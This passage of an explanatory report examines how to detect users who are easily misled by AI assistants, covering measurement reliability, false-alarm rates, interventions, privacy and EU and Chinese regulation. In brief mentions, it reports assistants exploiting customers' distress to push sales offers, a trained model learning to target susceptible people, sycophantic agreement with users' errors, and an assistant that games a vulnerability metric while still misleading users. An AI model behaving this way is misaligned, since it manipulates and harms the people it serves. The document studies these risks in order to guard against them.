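To measure the effect on one person, Norbury and Seymour recommend a repeated cross-over trial, in which each patient gets both the drug and the placebo more than once. A user may remember a question they have already answered, so a researcher would need many questions of similar difficulty and would randomly choose which to present with a wrong answer and which with no answer. Suppose a person's true error rates are 70% with a wrong answer and 40% with no answer. With 20 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around the 30-point difference extends about 29 points either way, and with 80 of each kind, about 15. The design also assumes that one treatment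 wears off before the next begins, but a user who discovers that one answer was wrong will read the next one differently.

A simpler test can at least show whether conversations affect some people more than others. In the PUPPET conversations, the shifts in people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose another group rated the same statements twice with an unrelated chat in between, and their ratings shifted with a standard deviation of 15. If the effects of the PUPPET conversations are independent of this random movement, those effects have a standard deviation of √(22² − 15²), or about 16. If the comparison group's standard deviation were also 22, there would be no sign of such differences between people, and a detector might have nothing to predict. Norbury and Seymour note that some researchers want a check like this before anyone tries to predict who responds.

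### Four kinds of ground truth

A detector also needs ground truth, the independent record of what really happened. The usual sources each leave something out.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | That the answer was wrong and the user accepted it | The assistant's own errors, and topics too risky for planting any |
| Self-report | What the user thinks happened | Influence the user didn't notice |
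| Later regret or a bad outcome | Harm that came to light | Errors nobody discovered |
| Expert labels | That the answer was wrong | Whether the user believed it |

Planting errors in answers is the strongest of these methods, because the researcher knows the truth and can randomly assign who sees an error. But researchers can plant errors anywhere, whereas a model's own errors probably cluster on hard or unusual questions, where users are also least able to catch them. A detector that works on planted errors may therefore do worse on real ones.

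Self-reports can change without behaviour changing, and vice versa. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. In another study it cites, people relied more on an AI as tasks became complex and uncertain, but their trust in it stayed the same.

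Two self-reports from the same person can suggest different conclusions. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a language model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views and how strongly they held their initial arguments. Many reported a fairly large change, yet people who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way. Both answers may be sincere, since someone can learn a lot and keep their position. But a researcher's estimate of how many people the models had swayed would depend heavily on which question they asked.

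*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes counting a case as overreliance when someone relied on the model and didn't achieve what they wanted. If the user was seeking advice, this would be judged days or weeks later. This approach makes sense for open-ended tasks with no correct answer, but the result depends partly on luck. If the tax office had overlooked the man's withdrawal, his case would count as appropriate reliance.

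Regret has a similar weakness. Suppose an assistant misleads 100 of 1,000 users, 30 of them find out and regret what they did, and 20 of the other 900 regret their decisions for unrelated reasons. A survey would count 50 regretful users, only 30 of whom had been misled, and would miss the 70 misled users who still believe the wrong answer.

Experts can check whether an answer about a tax rule is correct, but they have to guess what the user believed. They can also agree often by chance when misleading conversations are rare. Two experts who each marked a random 5% of conversations as misleading would agree on 90.5% of all conversations, because both would leave most of them unmarked. A study that reports 90% agreement on such labels therefore hasn't shown that the labels are reliable unless it also corrects for chance.

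### Strong effects and unreliable scores

Suppose researchers have a signal and a trustworthy measure of who gets misled. Both will contain random error, which makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how consistently a measure ranks people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman, which can be written as

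observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27. The signal then appears to account for about 7.5% of the variation in the outcome instead of 25%. A study needs about 29 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 100 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.27. Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this does not improve a detector, which still relies on the noisy score.

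A detector built on the effects that psychologists replicate most easily can fail, because those effects may not reliably distinguish one person from another. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven classic tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. Opposing arrows slow people down in experiment after experiment, yet the reliability of each student's slowdown was only 0.40 in one group and 0.57 in another. In a task with large letters made of small ones, students responded faster to the large letters by a similar average amount in each session, but the reliability of this difference was zero. A questionnaire on impulsiveness, designed to tell people apart, had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91 in the same students.

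This is the reliability paradox. An experimental effect is easiest to replicate when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but then there is little left to rank people by:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

With 20 questions of each kind, as in the cross-over trial above, chance alone gives a person's score a standard error of about 15 points. If people's true susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and nothing changes between sessions, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31. Someone who scored 30 points above average would be expected to score only about 9 points above average in a repeat. With 80 questions of each kind, the reliability would rise to 0.64.

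Susceptibility to anchoring is especially hard to measure. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) asked 78 people to estimate quantities such as the height of a mountain after a high or low anchor. The anchors had a significant effect on 14 of the 17 questions analysed. Weber and Röseler then scored each person's susceptibility in four ways and checked whether the scores were consistent across questions. The best score had a reliability of 0.15. The reliability estimates for the other three were negative, so they set them to zero.

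Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, combined more than 50,000 anchored estimates from many experiments. The susceptibility scores had very low reliability for most tasks, and in the few cases where reliability was acceptable, the researchers doubted that the scores measured anchoring.

A general tendency to take advice seems easier to measure. *Assimilation to External Cues* (Rebholz, Röseler and Groß) reanalysed three published experiments with 344 people in total. It found no reliability in measures of anchoring but high reliability in measures of how far people moved towards advice. An assistant could plausibly learn that a user tends to accept what it says.

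Learning whether the user can tell right answers from wrong ones is harder, because discrimination is a difference between two follow rates. Suppose each rate has a reliability of 0.8, the two correlate at 0.7 across people, and they are equally spread out. Then:

reliability of the difference = (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33

The sum of the same two rates, which reflects acceptance bias, has a reliability of about 0.88. So the same data can give a good measure of how accepting a user is but a poor measure of how discerning they are.

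Reliable questionnaires don't solve the measurement problem. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports a test-retest reliability of 0.87 for a scale of dependency on generative AI, but warns that a high or low trust score can't by itself establish good judgement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. Its own experiment instead asks people after each decision how much they trust the assistant, to see whether that rating predicts what they do with the next recommendation.

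More data and better tasks both make scores more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that, among over 250 people tested over several days, scores became more reliable with more trials, though some may need more than one session to become stable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned tasks gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. The assistant had only one trial from the man with the pension, and assistants rarely get close to 100 comparable trials from one person.

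### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose an assistant is wrong in 2% of conversations, and each wrong answer misleads one user in six. Then users are misled in one conversation in 300. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag about 3,000 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
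|---|---|---|---|
| User misled | 3,000 | 333 | 3,333 |
| User not misled | 9,967 | 986,700 | 996,667 |
| Total | 12,967 | 987,033 | 1,000,000 |

Only 3,000 of the 12,967 alerts, about 23%, are right. In a laboratory test where half of the users had been misled, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be right, so a result from a balanced dataset is very weak evidence of how the detector will perform in use.

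Catching more misled users would barely increase the share of alerts that are right. With a 1% false-alarm rate, even a detector that missed nobody would be right in only 25% of its alerts, whereas cutting that rate to 0.3% would raise the figure to 50%. Even a 1% rate is optimistic. The best transcript detector that Jiang and colleagues tested was about 83% accurate on a balanced set of sales pushes. A detector with that accuracy for both misled users and everyone else would raise about 172,000 alerts per million conversations, and fewer than 2% of them would be right.

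A detector's alerts are much more likely to be right on topics where the assistant makes more mistakes. If the assistant gets 20% of questions about early pension withdrawals wrong and still misleads one in six of the users who receive a wrong answer, it misleads users in one conversation in 30, and about 76% of the original detector's alerts would be right. Knowing which topics the assistant often gets wrong can therefore improve the alerts more than knowing more about the user.

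### Other tasks, languages, models and months

These calculations assume that a detector stays accurate outside the experiment that produced it, but the experiments have covered a narrow range of people and conditions. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI.

Need for cognition is a signal that transfers badly between tasks. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on it were less likely to give in to a faulty chatbot, and Jones and colleagues found a weaker tendency in the same direction. Among the Italians in Carrillo and colleagues' study, however, higher scorers reported more opinion change. The outcomes differ, since a bat-and-ball problem has one correct answer, while a conversation about climate change may give a thoughtful person good reasons to reconsider. But a detector trained on either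 task would rank people in the wrong order on the other.

The relationship between a signal and people's errors can also change with the stakes. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to wrong AI advice raised people's confidence by about 10 points less when money depended on their answers, but it reduced their accuracy by about the same amount. A confidence threshold set in an unpaid experiment would therefore flag the wrong number of people when something is at stake, even though the advice misleads them about as often.

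Carrillo and colleagues also had to use another language model to translate their Italian conversations, because their classifier of logical fallacies worked on English. Translation could cause more errors in a detector that relies on hedges, because a translator can easily turn a polite "perhaps" into an expression of real doubt or drop it.

How predictable people are may also depend on the assistant. In the same study, the measured features of participants and their conversations accounted for 17% of the variation in reported opinion change across all four models, but 26% among people who had talked to Claude Sonnet 3.7. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and a developer can replace a model overnight. Even a better model can make a detector's alerts less reliable. If an update cuts the assistant's errors to a fifth, so that one conversation in 1,500 misleads its user, the same detector's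 share of correct alerts falls from 23% to about 6%.

Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether a person is usually vulnerable or was only vulnerable that day. The Italian study helps somewhat because it used four weekly conversations. Allowing each participant their own average raised the share of variation accounted for from 17% to 55%, so people differed consistently over the month in ways that the measured features mostly failed to capture. Part of this difference may only be a habit of using the high or low end of a slider. The participants were also unusually persistent, since the researchers had aimed to invite 2,545 people and only 814 completed all four sessions. The study can't show whether the same people would still stand out after a year of daily use, when some will have caught the assistant in an error and others will have stopped looking for errors.

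### Measuring changes the user

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know what a person would have predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation. Without that prediction, they can't compare the person's decision with the best combination of the prediction and the recommendation. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a procedure with several steps, such as answering, seeing the advice and answering again. But people may defend an answer they have just written down, as the puzzle studies by Cohen and colleagues hinted, so measuring reliance this way may also reduce it.

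Warnings may change people less. Weber and Röseler told participants about anchoring beforehand and asked them to resist it, but the anchors still influenced them. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning weakened the effect or made the individual scores less reliable, for example because some people tried to correct for the anchor and others didn't.

The assistant's behaviour may also change in response to the measurement, if its developer trains it to lower the vulnerability score. Suppose the score counts users who hesitate or object and then agree. Before training, wrong answers mislead 100 users in a test, and 60 of them object first. After training, the assistant's answers address the likely objection in advance, so only 20 of the 100 object. The score has fallen by two thirds, but the assistant still misleads all 100 users. In the study by Williams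 and colleagues, filtering the booking assistant's training data likewise replaced one harmful behaviour with another. A developer can guard against this by separately measuring what users believe and keeping that measure out of the training.

### Errors that fall on some users more than others

Many of the signals depend on how people read and type, so they can be misleading for people who read or type in unusual ways. A second-language reader may copy every answer into a translation tool. On an ordinary chat page, this looks like the copying that was associated with high overreliance in the study by Liu and colleagues, though the user may be reading with particular care. A blind user with a screen reader may produce no mouse movements. People who dictate or have a tremor will pause and delete text for reasons unrelated to doubt. Older people may read more slowly, so a cut-off for "slow"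 based on the participants in the Liu study, whose average age was 22, would not suit most of them.

An acceptable overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose second-language writers account for 5% of conversations, and the detector catches 90% of misled users in every group. When users are not misled, it raises false alarms in 5% of second-language writers' conversations and 0.8% of everyone else's.

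| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Users misled | 167 | 3,167 |
| Misled users flagged | 150 | 2,850 |
| False alarms | 2,492 | 7,575 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 6% | 27% |

The overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, but second-language writers are more than six times as likely as everyone else to trigger a false alarm. Almost all alerts about them are wrong.

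Giving every group the same error rates would remove that difference but could create another. If one group really is misled three times as often as the others, in one conversation in 100 instead of one in 300, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 48% of its alerts about that group and 23% of its alerts about the others. With a detector this imperfect, developers can't equalise both the error rates and the share of correct alerts, so they have to decide which matters more for what the alert will trigger.

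### A study that would validate a detector

A convincing test would use a finished detector. Its developers would fix the inputs, the threshold and the definition of success before the test, and the participants would be people who had not contributed training data.

Suppose 600 people each use an assistant in three sessions over three months. They include at least 100 who write in a second language, 100 who use assistive technology and 100 who are over 65. In each session they ask 20 questions to which the researchers know the answers, on topics where a wrong answer can't hurt anyone, such as the tax rules of an invented country. The assistant answers two randomly chosen questions wrongly, says it can't help with another two chosen at random, and answers the rest correctly. This keeps its error rate at 10%, far below the 50% in many experiments, and produces 3,600 wrong answers and 3,600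 withheld ones.

The detector scores each moment before the assistant replies, using the user's question and anything earlier. Afterwards the participant states what they believe, and the researchers calculate, separately for high and low scores:

effect of the wrong answer = share with the false belief after a wrong answer − share with the false belief after no answer

Suppose a detector scores moments by how easily people could be misled. In the highest-scoring tenth, 75% of people hold the false belief after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 35% of those who see none. That is an effect of 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several answers. If the effect in the other moments is 15 points, the detector has identified moments when people are easier to mislead. If the effect there is also 40 points, it hasn't,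 however well its scores match the number of errors people accept. This comparison doesn't require knowing what any one person would have believed without the wrong answer.

Copying, reading time and objections come after the reply and depend on it, so they need a different comparison, between the wrong answers and the 16 correct answers in each session. If users copy right and wrong answers equally fast before accepting them, fast copying is a habit and doesn't indicate a mistake. The researchers would also check whether these signals improve on a prediction from initial confidence and the topic alone.

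Only half of the participants would rate their confidence before each reply, so that the researchers could measure the effect of asking. The researchers would report sensitivity and false alarms for each group of users, and repeat the test in another language and with a model that was new to the detector. Participants would receive corrections at the end of each session, except for some who would receive them only at the end of the study, because corrections might make people trust the assistant less in the next session.

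The detector would still need a trial in ordinary use, where researchers can't ethically plant errors about real pensions. Experts could check the assistant's answers in 400 randomly chosen alerts and ask the users some weeks later what they had believed and done. If about 23% of the alerts were right, this sample would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. Missed cases would be far harder to find, because at the rates above they make up only about one in 3,000 conversations without an alert. Experts who read 10,000 of these conversations would expect to find about three. Researchers would therefore have to rely mainly on the planted errors to estimate how many misled users the detector catches, and they would have to repeat the measurement whenever the assistant changed.

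## Using the signals: interventions, misuse and law

A detector that passed such a trial would still only identify moments when someone is easy to mislead, and the assistant would then have to act on them. It could ask the man what he thinks the tax rule is before answering, show how uncertain its answer is, prompt him to check, make him wait before acting, or refer him to a person at the tax office. Any of these might stop him from believing a wrong answer of "tax-free", but might also make him doubt a correct one.

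### Effects on wrong and right answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a randomised experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two hard law school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often.

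One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth saw an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported.

The table covers the law school questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The values of d′ and c follow from the published rates.

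| Advice shown | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Without a stated answer | 37% | 42% | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people accept clearly fewer wrong answers. They also seem to have made people reject more right ones, although those increases were not statistically significant. Only the reminder reduced both kinds of error, and Bo and colleagues report that it significantly raised the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04).

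That gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because a comparison of two identical rates has a p-value of 0.5, and a two-sided test would give 1. A two-sided p-value for the reminder would be nearer 0.08. The researchers also made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and the reminder produced no significant gain in this ratio in the jar task. They point out that people may stop noticing a fixed reminder, and this experiment took only about ten minutes. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a warning icon alone did not reduce trust.

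Withholding the answer had a much larger downside in the jar task, where participants had to finish a calculation to get the model's number. When the advice was worse than their own guess, the share who moved towards it fell from 85% to 57%. But when the advice was better, the share who ignored it rose from 9% to 33%, probably because some people decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. On the law school questions, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and increased rejection of right advice by 14. Let w be the share of disagreements in which the assistant is wrong, and suppose that accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one. Highlighting then does more good than harm if

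18 × w × k > 14 × (1 − w)

If the assistant is wrong in 10% of disagreements (w = 0.1), highlighting helps only when k is above 7, so it would do more harm than good for pub trivia. For the pension question, where k was 20 in an earlier example, it would help whenever the assistant was wrong in more than about 4% of disagreements. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of highlighting, because people who reject wrong advice often keep a wrong answer of their own. Participants started out right on only 36% of the law school questions, and none of the three interventions significantly changed their final accuracy.

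Cohen and colleagues later tested another way of showing uncertainty, also on law school questions but with only 20 people per group. Showing the model's probability for each option, instead of its answer alone, raised recovery from wrong answers from 27.5% to 35.0%, but also raised rejection of right answers from 37.5% to 45.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (47.0% against 48.5%). Explanations written by human experts did better than the probabilities on both measures, with 36.2% recovery and 31.7% rejection, but worse than the language model's own explanations.

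The traffic lights in the physicians' trial described earlier seem to have helped more, perhaps because they came from other language models, which could flag errors that the adviser had presented with confidence. A model's own probabilities are of little use for catching such errors.

### Asking first, slowing down and referring to a person

None of this shows whether asking for the user's answer first helps, because everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, including the group that saw unchanged advice. The researchers consider answering first an intervention itself because it makes people think before they see the advice. They suspect that people who skip this step rely on language models more.

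In a real conversation, asking users for their answer first also shows the assistant what they think. A sycophantic assistant might then agree with a mistaken "I think it's tax-free", which would make the error harder to catch. A developer could avoid this by having the assistant write its answer before it receives the user's.

Slowing people down does not necessarily make them more careful. In the same experiment, the reminder added the least time and had the best results on the law school questions. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to their first attempt, without improving their overall judgement of it. The added time came from extra work, not an enforced wait, so we can't tell from this experiment what a simple delay would do.

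An increase in users' confidence does not show that an intervention has worked. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, which could lead them to switch to an assistant that never signals uncertainty.

Referring the man to someone at the tax office could correct the answer itself, if that person knows the rule. But it takes a lot of staff time. At the false-alarm rates in the earlier example, staff would take more than four calls for every caller the assistant had misled. Referral makes most sense when a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse, as with a pension withdrawal, whether or not the detector flags the caller.

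### Triggering help

Liu and colleagues argue that help should appear only when a user's behaviour suggests a need for it. They object to giving everyone the same help because explanations can backfire, statements of uncertainty are often badly calibrated, and making people think harder can lead them to reject good advice. Their study didn't test any intervention, and the trials by Bo and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same kind of help, so none of the three tested help triggered by a user's behaviour.

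The highlighting results can at least show how well a trigger would have to perform. The table compares three ways of deciding when to highlight across 1,000 disagreements, where the assistant is wrong in 100. It assumes that highlighting has the same effect on everyone.

| When highlighting appears | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 18 fewer | 126 more |
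| For the 40% of users who accept answers most readily | 7 fewer | 50 more |
| On 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 11 fewer | 13 more |

Showing highlighting only to users who accept answers readily prevents fewer errors than showing it to everyone, and causes fewer needless rejections. The ratio stays at about seven needless rejections per prevented error, because these users get right and wrong answers in the same proportion as everyone else. A signal about the user improves the ratio only if highlighting works better on the selected users, which is possible because they accept more wrong answers to begin with. A signal about the answer can improve the ratio even if all users respond alike.

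Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the final answers to their visual puzzles would have been under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever the model gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The final answers would have kept 95.0% of the AI's right answers instead of 75.8%, but corrected only 31.2% of its wrong ones instead of 37.5%. The gain therefore came from preventing needless rejections of right answers. The calculation used answers that people had already given, so it doesn't show how their behaviour might have changed in response to the rule.

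A proper trial of a user-based trigger would need four groups: one that always gets the intervention, one that never does, one that gets it when the signal appears, and one that gets it just as often as the third but at random moments. Without the random group, an improvement over constant warnings could mean only that people pay more attention to rare warnings.

### A score that also helps a persuader

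An assistant could use a score that identifies people who are easy to mislead to decide whom to warn, but a seller could use the same score to decide whom to target. In the imagined validation study in the previous section, a wrong answer changed beliefs by an average of 17.5 percentage points overall and by 40 points in the highest-scoring tenth of moments. A company that could pitch a false sales claim 100,000 times would therefore persuade about 17,500 people if it chose moments at random and about 40,000 if it chose only high-scoring ones.

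An inaccurate score may be more useful to a seller than to someone trying to protect users. Users will learn to dismiss warnings if three out of four are needless, but a seller loses very little when three out of four pitches fail. The score pays for itself if it raises the seller's average success rate, so sellers can use it before it is accurate enough for a good warning system.

The company that runs the assistant might also collect the score to protect users and later use it for sales. Developers can reduce this risk by deleting scores at the end of each conversation and by keeping them away from the model that writes the answers. A model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target susceptible people, and access to a ready-made score would make that easier to learn.

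### Privacy, consent and paternalism

Using these signals to protect people also means monitoring them. Someone who asks an assistant about a pension has not agreed to let it estimate how gullible they are at that moment. The data behind that estimate, such as typing errors, pauses and late-night use, can also hint at a disability, an illness or money trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* describes how companies tailor assistants to users' preferences, behaviour and surroundings, so they may already hold much of this data. Users who agree to personalised answers have not thereby agreed to a psychological assessment.

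Asking for separate consent would help, but the people who most need protection may be least able to judge the request. Users who accept a chatbot's answers without reading them will probably also consent without reading the terms.

One objection is that this is paternalistic, because adults are entitled to act on a quick answer, even a foolish one. If the assistant withholds an answer from the man because he seems tired, but gives it to a more alert customer, it is treating him as less competent based on a guess. FOSI's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* (2026) raises the same worry about young users, since tools meant to protect them may compromise their agency. It also gives the main counterargument, that fixed filters react to keywords and miss the distress that leads a child to look for harmful material. An assistant whose rules ignore the user will sometimes miss why an answer is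 dangerous to that person.

One proposed safeguard is to calculate the score on the user's device, so that data on typing and pauses never reaches the company. This keeps the score private if the device also shows the warning, but if the device instead requests a more cautious answer from the company's server, the request reveals that the user scored high.

Another option is to show people their own scores, which would let them object and might make them more careful. But a score based on 20 questions of each kind would be very noisy, as the earlier reliability calculation showed. Someone who scored well by luck might be told he is hard to fool and stop checking answers.

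Developers could avoid much of the problem by assessing answers instead of users. A system can flag a doubtful answer for everyone who receives it, without profiling anyone. This doesn't require the right answer, because disagreement between several models can be enough to justify a warning. The approach fails when all the models make the same mistake, and it doesn't identify users who will ignore the flag. But it would avoid treating slow readers or second-language writers as gullible, and it wouldn't give sellers a list of easy targets.

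### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company can break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

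The list in Article 5(1)(b) does not include low confidence, tiredness, hurry or ignorance of tax law. On a plain reading, the article would therefore not cover an assistant that exploited a healthy, comfortably-off man's doubts late at night. It could apply if his doubts came from a listed cause, such as a cognitive disability or old age. His loan might count as an economic situation, but the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example, so an ordinary debt may not be serious enough.

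In the company-goal audit described earlier, assistants used both customers' distress and their lack of money to push an offer. Exploiting their lack of money could fall under Article 5(1)(b), but exploiting distress alone probably would not.

Article 5(1)(a) may fill some of this gap. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also requires significant harm, but not a particular vulnerability. A regulator would still have to show that the assistant used such a technique. An unintentional error about pension tax violates neither rule, even if it costs the man thousands.

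Article 5(1)(b) restricts how a system uses a person's vulnerabilities, so it can allow a detector that only protects people. Article 5(1)(f) bans the inference itself when an AI system infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could therefore break the law by using an assistant that detects pupils' anxiety, even if the aim is to help them.

Whether this ban applies depends on the signal. The preamble lists emotions such as sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as fatigue. Low confidence in an answer is arguably a judgement about one's knowledge, not an emotion. The Act also defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, although the ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention such data. If courts apply that definition, the ban would cover anxiety inferred from heart rate or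 skin conductance, but not from a typed "I'm worried about this".

Fines for breaking the Article 5 bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services, such as companion chatbots, that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt unless they involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A pension assistant that doesn't provide it would therefore be exempt, even if it misled many people.

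The final Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services require providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy, and set out what providers must do in particular cases (complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
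| The user is a minor | Switch to a mode for minors or take other prescribed measures |
| Extreme mood swings | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| A major financial loss, under way or already suffered, or clear signs of a threat to life or health | Step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI |

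None of these duties requires a provider to detect low confidence or acceptance of a false answer. The duty about financial loss comes closest. If the man told a companion chatbot that he was about to withdraw 40,000, the provider might have to intervene. But a system that wrongly treated the withdrawal as tax-free would not detect the tax loss.

An earlier draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published for comment in December 2025, would have required more monitoring. Providers would have needed "user state recognition" and would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* called this a new layer of psychological monitoring. The final text drops that wording, along with a requirement for a human to take over when a user says they intend to commit suicide. Some monitoring is still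 needed because providers' safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme states. Xinhua (2026) still summarised the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

The rules also ban psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun read the ban as covering improper sales and investment advice. It isn't limited to particular kinds of vulnerability, so it could cover an AI companion that exploited a user's passing self-doubt. The draft also named misleading information as a means of inducing such decisions, but the final wording omits it.

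Providers may not pass users' conversation data to third parties without clear consent unless another law allows it. This limits the sale of vulnerability scores based on conversations, but not necessarily a provider's own use of them. The penalties are also small. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health.

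The rules now give special protections to minors and older people. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules should also take users' mental condition into account. This would cover people whom an age limit misses, but a provider would first have to identify them, either by asking about their mental health or by inferring it from what they write.
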